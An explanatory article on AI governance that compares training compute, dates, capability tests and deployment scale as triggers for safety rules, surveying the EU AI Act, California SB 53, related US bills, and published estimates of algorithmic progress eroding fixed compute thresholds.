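# Which Measure of AI Progress Should Safety Rules Be Tied To?

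## What does it mean to tie a safety rule to a measure of AI progress?

AI safety rules are laws and company commitments meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They include the European Union's AI Act, laws in American states such as California, and scaling policies, in which AI developers say what safeguards they will apply as their models grow more capable. All of these rules set different requirements for different models. For example, a duty to test for knowledge of bioweapons makes sense for the most capable systems but not for a spam filter. Each rule therefore needs a criterion for which models must meet which requirements.

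Policymakers usually tie a safety rule to AI progress by choosing a measurable quantity, the rule's index, and attaching a duty to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state by a working group on AI policy, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to anyone above it. Thresholds are common in other fields. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with annual revenue under $500,000 are exempt from certain record-keeping duties in labour law. Much of the difficulty with AI is that the meaning of the available quantities changes from year to year, while a bank's assets mean roughly the same thing.

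### The four jobs of an index

A hypothetical rule requires any company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computation to test how well the model can break into computer systems. If the model completes half of the test tasks, the company must guard the model's files against theft. It must repeat the test every six months as long as the model has more than a million users. Each January, a regulator resets the computation figure so that the rule continues to cover roughly the ten strongest models.

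The computation figure sets the rule's scope, meaning whom it covers. The test score is a trigger, since the duty to guard the files starts when the score reaches half. Six months is the cadence, meaning how often a duty recurs. The January reset is revision, the procedure for changing the threshold itself. The rule needs all four parts. Without a cadence, a company could test a model once and then improve it for two years without testing it again. Without revision, a rule written for ten companies could come to cover hundreds as computation gets cheaper.

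Nothing forces a lawmaker to use the same index for all four jobs, and the invented rule does not. It draws on all four of the main candidates:

- Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. It is by far the most common index in AI policy: the EU AI Act draws a line at 10²⁵ operations, and a since-revoked American executive order drew one at 10²⁶.
- Calendar dates can start a duty on a given day or repeat it every so many months.
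- Test results show what a model can do. American law on children's products works this way when it sets a limit on lead and has laboratories test for it.
- Deployment scale is how widely people use a model, and developer size is how big the company behind it is. The EU already puts heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, and American workplace-safety law partly exempts firms with ten employees or fewer from keeping injury logs.

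### How a model is made and used

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. This gives the model broad knowledge, but it does not yet behave like a useful assistant.

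Post-training comes next. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this is the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

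Once the model is finished, it performs inference each time it turns a prompt into a reply. Inference doesn't change the model's parameters.

Post-training used to account for very little of the computation used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the computation spent on pre-training, and advised regulators not to count it. That advice is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. The EU AI Act counts computation from both pre-training and post-training, so two rules with the same threshold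 can differ in what they count.

### Counting the computation

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication done by a computer chip. A FLOP count measures the total number of operations, not how fast a chip performs them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, in operations per second, to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that rate for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

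For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute before training has even begun:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) explains where the six comes from. Passing a token forward through the model to get a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and passing the error back to find out how each parameter should change takes about four.

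Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. This would take a single A100 more than 900 years.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network. For these models, N in the formula should be the number of parameters active per token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists an open model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. With 17 trillion tokens, the active count gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about thirty times higher, and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

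Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts the total at roughly ten operations per parameter for each token: two for the forward pass that writes the attempt, two for another forward pass to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and the usual six for the learning step.

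Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × N × D FLOP, as *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) explains. A 1,000-token reply from the 100-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a tiny fraction of what training took. But after 45 trillion tokens of output, inference would have used as much computation as training did, and a popular model can produce far more output than that.

### Why the same capability can take less training

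If a given amount of training always bought the same ability, choosing an index would be easy. Three developments break the link.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It improves as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. According to estimates collected in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. In a recent sign of this, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

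Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost, because someone else has already paid to develop that ability.

Inference scaling means getting better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. Neither method changes its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the compute thresholds now in use do not cover inference.

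### What makes a good index

Heim and Koessler judge training compute and alternative measures by a list of desirable features, and the California report has a shorter list. Together, the two lists give about six tests.

The index should follow risk. This is the most important test and the hardest to pass, because nobody can measure risk directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, calls inputs such as computation "only a proxy" for what a system can do. Capability is itself a proxy for the harm a system might cause, which also depends on who uses the system and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations from training compute to a model's prediction error, then to capability, and then to risk. Each correlation is loose, so compute and risk can diverge widely.

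A safety rule should be tied to a measure that is known before the harm occurs. A developer can estimate training compute while still drawing up the budget, but can get test results only once there is a model to test, and can count users only after release. This timing limits what a rule can require. A duty to handle training data carefully is no use if the developer learns a year after training ended that the duty applied.

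When money is at stake, companies may try to game the measure a rule is tied to. A company that trains with less compute to stay under a threshold will end up with a weaker model if its methods stay the same, so this does little to defeat the rule's purpose. But a company may be able to get a low score on a dangerous-capability test without weakening its model. A rule based on company size can also be gamed if a company can put its riskiest work in a small subsidiary.

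Someone outside the company must be able to check the figure at a reasonable cost. The California report warns of "widespread null compliance" where companies alone decide whether a law covers them, and cites earlier AI policy in New York. Training compute could in principle be checked from outside, because the firms that rent out computing power can see how much a customer uses. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the existing compute rules rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

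Developers need to know their duties in advance. A date in a statute is fully predictable, but a test score is much less so, because a company may spend a great deal on training a model and learn only at the end which rules it must follow.

The index should also stay valid as the technology changes. Algorithmic efficiency, distillation and inference scaling can all make a fixed compute threshold less valid. Other measures can become outdated too, since a test that was hard two years ago may barely distinguish today's models from one another. The California report concludes that lawmakers need a way to change the metrics themselves, not just the thresholds.

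No candidate measure passes all six tests, and doing better on one can mean doing worse on another. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) gives the standard example: training compute can be measured reliably but may be a poor proxy for risk, while data on how people use a model may be very informative about risk but hard to collect. Researchers disagree about how much reliability is worth giving up for relevance. Some defend compute thresholds, some reject them, and others would accept them only alongside a more direct measure of risk.

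### Missed models and needless coverage

An imperfect index leads to two kinds of error: missed models, which are dangerous but left out of the rule, and needless coverage, which burdens harmless models.

Suppose there are six models in the world. Three are dangerous, and they took 6 × 10²⁴, 5 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The first of these is a distilled copy of a stronger model. The other three are harmless and took 2 × 10²⁴, 2 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The last took that much because its developer used old and wasteful methods. A regulator must choose how much training compute a model can use before a safety rule applies to it.

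| Threshold (FLOP) | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0 | 3 |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 2 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 0 |

Raising the computation threshold exempts more harmless models but also more dangerous ones, and lowering it covers more of both. No threshold can exempt every harmless model and cover every dangerous one, because some of the harmless models took more computation than some of the dangerous ones.

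The right threshold then depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which depends on the duty. If a company only has to fill in a form, covering a model needlessly imposes little burden, and a low threshold makes sense. If the company has to delay a release for six months, covering the wrong model is a serious burden, and the case for a higher threshold is stronger. Heim and Koessler also conclude that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. But the strictest duties are usually meant to prevent the worst harms, so missing a model does the most damage in those cases.

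Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the regulator needs a measure that better separates dangerous models from the rest. A test of dangerous capabilities might flag the distilled model and clear the wasteful one, provided the test works and the developer has not found a way around it.

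## How do training-compute thresholds work, and why did lawmakers choose them?

Lawmakers have mostly tied their rules to training compute despite its errors as a measure, and they have borrowed each other's thresholds. American rules use 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's strictest tier for AI models starts at 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold, enough to go from the European threshold to the American one, in about 20 months.

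| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models using biological sequence data | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety-test results | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy | Applies since August 2025 |
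| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and $100 million in compute costs | Follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, report incidents | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model, report safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
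| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Signed December 2025, later amended |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Much as in California, plus a yearly outside audit | Signed July 2026, in force from January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ and $50 million in revenue | Publish a report with each new model, report incidents | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model, report incidents | Introduced in Congress July 2026 |

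### How the numbers spread

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in October 2023. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to, had to notify the federal government, describe how it protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For models using biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, according to *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the language-model developer Cohere. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

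The 10²⁶ figure outlasted the order. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it the reference point for most of the state bills that followed. It was also a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU AI Act, who were working on rules for general-purpose models at around the same time.

The EU set a lower threshold and gave it a different legal role. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators can establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. Crossing that threshold is therefore the easiest way for a model to be classified as posing systemic risk, but the European Commission can also designate a model below it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10²³ figure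 for general-purpose models comes from Commission guidelines rather than the Act itself, and carries much lighter duties.

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million worth of compute to train. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and companies running large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

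A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, with the same 10²⁶ threshold and much lighter duties. Published accounts differ on whom it covers. According to CSIS, it applies only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes revenue as a test only for a higher tier of "large" developers.

The statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), supports the Forum's reading. Anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or starts to, is a "frontier developer", so a start-up with no revenue would be covered from the day it began a large enough training run. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million have further duties, chiefly to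 publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), though CSIS gives the starting date as January 2027.

Other states then followed California's template. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a $100 million cost test, as SB 1047 did, but the final version dropped the cost test. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an annual independent audit. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, Latham & Watkins expects the audits to begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

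Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold but exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as part of the same framework. The new bill drops the revenue exemption for the basic tier and uses revenue and spending to define two higher tiers. A clause aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws would also bar states from imposing new obligations of the same kind.

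Its prospects are uncertain. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both chambers in November, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

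### The case for compute as a first filter

The thresholds roughly mark where the frontier of AI stood when lawmakers wrote them. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. In a passage that Cohere quotes, the European Commission justified its threshold by saying that the capabilities of models above it "are not yet well enough understood". That is a reason to examine those models more closely, and Heim and Koessler defend using compute thresholds for this purpose.

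Their central idea is that heavier duties should rest on better measures. A crude but cheap measure should trigger only duties that cost little and are easy to undo. Expensive or lasting restrictions should wait for a measure that tracks risk more closely, even if it takes longer to obtain.

Under such a scheme, a company would estimate a model's training compute while planning the run. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the company would notify the regulator and take a few precautions, such as guarding the weights against theft during training. It would then test the finished model for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide which safeguards the model needed. The company could drop any precaution that proved unnecessary.

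Other fields already use thresholds this way. Heim and Koessler point to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a fuller study only if the contaminant does.

Besides being known early and hard to game, compute can be checked without much intrusion. Companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. But a capability test may require access to the model itself, which developers guard closely.

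A compute threshold is also attractive because it spares most universities and small companies without a separate exemption. Few of them could afford a training run large enough to cross it. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in computing and a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million. They assumed a low rental price for chips and left out staff and earlier experiments, so the real costs were higher.

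But this protection weakens over time. The same paper cites an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $7 million after seven years, and the threshold would cover much smaller developers than lawmakers intended.

California's legislature gave similar reasons for its choice. The findings at the start of SB 53 call for a law that tracks the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The statute also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. For each recommendation, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple coverage is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

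*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives another reason for using compute, which is that some abilities appear abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, then performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. If dangerous abilities can appear in the same way, tests on smaller models may give little warning. A developer training at a new scale would then have reason to take precautions before it has test results for the new model.

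Some researchers think these jumps come from the way tests are scored. On an all-or-nothing test, a model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit sum right scores zero, so steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* responds that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. This would apply to a cyberattack, which does damage only if every step works.

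### The objection that compute is a weak proxy

Cohere's primer summarizes the best-known case against compute thresholds, which Sara Hooker, then head of the company's research lab, made in a 2024 essay. She disputes the link between compute and capability, and the link between capability and risk.

The primer lists small models that are more capable than much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Developers can also improve a model by cleaning its training data, fine-tuning it or giving it tools, all of which may take little extra compute. A compute threshold could therefore subject a mediocre model to close scrutiny while a better one avoids it.

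The Falcon example is weaker than it looks because it compares parameter counts rather than training compute. Compute also depends on the number of training tokens, so a small model trained on far more text can close much of the gap in compute. Still, compute is only one of several things that determine what a model can do.

Cohere also cites tasks on which models got worse as training compute increased. Heim and Koessler discuss the same finding and add that performance on some of these tasks recovered when developers scaled models up further. Performance still generally improves with compute, though unevenly.

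The link between capability and risk is even weaker. The primer argues that risk also depends on a model's training data, where people use it and how much work its developer put into safety. A strong model with good safeguards may do less harm than a weaker one with none. Cohere contrasts AI with medicine and aviation, where thresholds for low birth weight or for obstacles near airports rest on a well-established connection to harm.

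The birth-weight comparison partly supports the other side. Birth weight is easy to measure, and doctors use it to pick out babies who need closer attention, much as a compute threshold is meant to pick out models. They can't tell from a low birth weight what is wrong with a baby, or whether anything is. But they have extensive evidence on how birth weight relates to later illness, and regulators have nothing comparable for training compute and catastrophes.

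The primer also warns that developers might put effort into staying under the threshold instead of making their models safer, and that safety researchers might neglect harms that existing models cause. Cohere has a commercial interest in how governments regulate models, but its arguments don't depend on that interest.

### What the filter reply concedes

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" and agree that it should not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute. Copyright and privacy problems can arise with a model of any size, and discrimination in hiring depends mainly on how an employer uses a model.

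The main dispute is over what should happen to a model once it crosses the threshold. Wrongly including a harmless model burdens its developer much less under SB 53, which mainly requires reports, than it would have under SB 1047, which would have required a way to shut the model down completely. The threshold is therefore easier to defend as a filter in SB 53, although both bills set it at 10²⁶ operations.

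When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, later tests can clear harmless models that cross it, but dangerous models below it never get tested. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore applies equally to the law he signed.

SB 53 is even narrower than its compute threshold suggests because it covers only foundation models, which train on broad data and can adapt to many different tasks. A specialized biology model that didn't meet this definition would fall outside the law however much compute its training used. Executive Order 14110 tried to cover such models with a separate threshold of 10²³, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

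The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk", and that this may require another law. The EU can act faster by designating individual models, if the Commission learns about the dangerous model in time.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This follows Heim and Koessler's advice, since the harshest measure depends on evidence about the particular model. But the bill defines frontier models by compute, so the Secretary could not use this power to suspend a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it were just as dangerous.

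Heim and Koessler's case also depends on more compute continuing to bring more capability. They expected any weakening of that relationship to be gradual. But they wrote that compute could become a worse proxy for risk, or stop being a useful one, if initial training came to matter less to what a model can do.

### The trouble with measuring it

There is no agreed standard for what to include when counting training compute. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, not earlier experiments. Heim and Koessler considered the exact method unimportant because training compute was growing so fast that small differences would soon be negligible. That is reasonable for tracking an industry trend, but it is less help to a company whose model is close to a legal threshold.

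A developer could arrive at three different compute totals for the same model, depending on what it counts. Suppose it uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Pre-training alone is below the 10²⁶ threshold. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law covers the model. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 doesn't mention.

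Outsiders have a harder time working out a model's training compute, because developers often keep the figures they need secret. CSIS relies on estimates by the research organization Epoch AI, which in May 2026 was tracking three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Such counts can easily be wrong about models near a threshold.

The formula for training compute multiplies parameters by training tokens, so errors in the two multiply as well. If an analyst knows each only to within a factor of two, the estimate may be up to four times too high or too low. For an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.25 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The analyst could be confident that the model was above the European threshold but could not tell whether it was above the American one.

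SB 53 does little to solve this problem. Developers must publish a report with each new model that lists its release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but they don't have to disclose its training compute. If a company publishes no report, the public may be unable to tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

The EU requires developers to notify the Commission when a model crosses its threshold, so the regulator should know even if the public doesn't. The FRONTIER Act would have large frontier developers register with a new official in the Commerce Department, who would keep a public list. The list would show which companies accept that the law covers them, but finding a company that wrongly failed to register would still require someone who can check its compute.

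## What happens to a fixed threshold when algorithms improve?

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to build a model as dangerous as today's strongest, and eventually such a model will fall below a fixed compute threshold. How long this takes depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that rate vary widely.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

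An estimate of 3× a year means that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To calculate this figure, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that this is hard because developers often keep their compute figures secret and most benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend.

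The standard estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They fitted a formula to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each model's performance to its size, training data and release date. If a newer model did better than an older one of the same size with the same amount of data, they attributed the difference to better algorithms. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3× a year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5× to 64×.

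The formula wrongly assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, concedes that this objection may be devastating.

The highest estimate, 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The institute, known as MIRI, is a Berkeley organization that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. The paper's method is simpler than Ho's. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to estimate how fast that minimum falls.

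A line like this may rest on only a few models, so one pair can distort it. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by that much every month, they would cut it by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Ho discards such obvious outliers, but less extreme ones are harder to spot.

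Most other estimates are in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on a common scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test. Its main method gives 6× a year, and two alternatives give 10× and 20×. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who can see data that outsiders can't, guessed about 4× a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

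### Where the gains come from

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho's 2024 study covers only pre-training, while MIRI's includes post-training. Some estimates count better training data as algorithmic progress, and others hold the data fixed. The same invention can also save far more compute in a large training run than in a small one.

Ho's team found that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They trained small language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the models needed to predict text equally well. Most components made a difference of less than 2×, and all of them together accounted for less than 10×, which left most of the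 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

They then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The gap kept widening as the models got larger. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, the team attributed 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data.

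Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the idea with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might save only about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A developer with a small budget would then gain little from an invention that greatly helped the largest labs.

If this is right, past rates of algorithmic progress may overstate how fast a threshold will erode. Once every developer uses transformers, the switch from LSTMs cannot reduce the compute needed for today's abilities any more, so further reductions must come from new improvements.

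But the evidence for this is thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model has, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. There are also direct signs that old abilities now take less compute to reach. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although the two took the same amount of compute to train. Similar comparisons among OpenAI's models suggest that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

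Better data may explain much of the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44×, or 1.9× a year. That is well below most other estimates, which would make sense if many improvements help mainly in larger runs. The experiment also left out post-training and everything that labs keep secret.

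Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a still lower figure of about 1.6× a year, with both the data and model size held fixed.

| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms only, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× |
| Patel and Han | Pre-training at small scale, including data | About 1.9×, if the gains multiply |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× |
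| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess in 2026) | All training | 10×, probably between 2× and 50× |
| MIRI | All training, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

A regulator needs to know the least compute anyone could use to build a dangerous model by any method. Better data and better post-training both reduce that amount, so the lowest figures in the table leave out too much. MIRI's method comes closest to answering the regulator's question, although its results are among the noisiest. Ho's guess of 10× is a reasonable middle figure, but nobody should write it into law as a constant.

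### How fast a threshold erodes

The calculation is short. If an ability takes C₀ FLOP today and algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C = C₀ / gᵗ

The table applies this to an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Rate (g) | Time until it takes 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.9 years | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
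| 10× | 1 year | 10²³ |
| 60× | 7 months | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The bottom row is hard to believe. A single Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations in about two and a half weeks. It seems very unlikely that one such chip could train a model as good as today's best in that time in 2029. The 60× rate probably describes a short burst or a few unusually efficient models.

Even the slower rates are a serious problem for a fixed threshold. If algorithms improve 3× a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed his executive order would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in December 2026, which is below even the European threshold.

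In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, considers how this trend would affect an international ban on training runs above a certain size. Each time dangerous models become possible below the limit, governments would have to lower it and monitor smaller groups of chips. If one consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model, limits on compute would no longer be workable. A reporting law would fail less severely, but it would also have to cover more and more developers to keep track of the same abilities.

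### Why both kinds of error grow

A fixed threshold misses some models, and developers with mediocre methods eventually cross it too, because training compute has grown about fourfold a year.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today with the best methods, and algorithms improve by 3× a year. One developer always uses the best methods. Another is always three years behind, so it needs 27 times as much compute for the same result. Both quadruple their training compute each year.

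| | Compute used today | Compute needed today | Compute used in two years | Compute needed in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient developer | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Wasteful developer | 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

Today a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP classifies both developers correctly, since neither has the dangerous ability and neither is covered. In two years it misclassifies both, because the efficient developer has the ability while using less than half the threshold compute, and the wasteful developer is covered but still lacks the ability.

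A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered GPT-4.5 and, if Epoch AI's estimates are right, missed OpenAI's o3, a stronger model. In May 2026, Epoch counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP, including GPT-4.5 but not o3. Yet GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

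### New abilities for the leaders

Better algorithms let developers with less compute reach existing abilities, and they also let the developers with the most compute reach abilities that nobody had before. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect.

New dangers should therefore tend to appear first at the leading companies and reach everyone else later. That delay is useful because, for example, if a leading model turns out to be good at finding software flaws, companies can fix them before smaller developers have a model that can do the same.

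How much time regulators have before other developers can match the leader's model depends on g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. A developer with the same methods and a tenth of the leader's compute would match that model in about 2.1 years at 3× a year, but in seven months at 60×. At the faster rate, regulators might barely have finished studying the model by the time others could build one like it.

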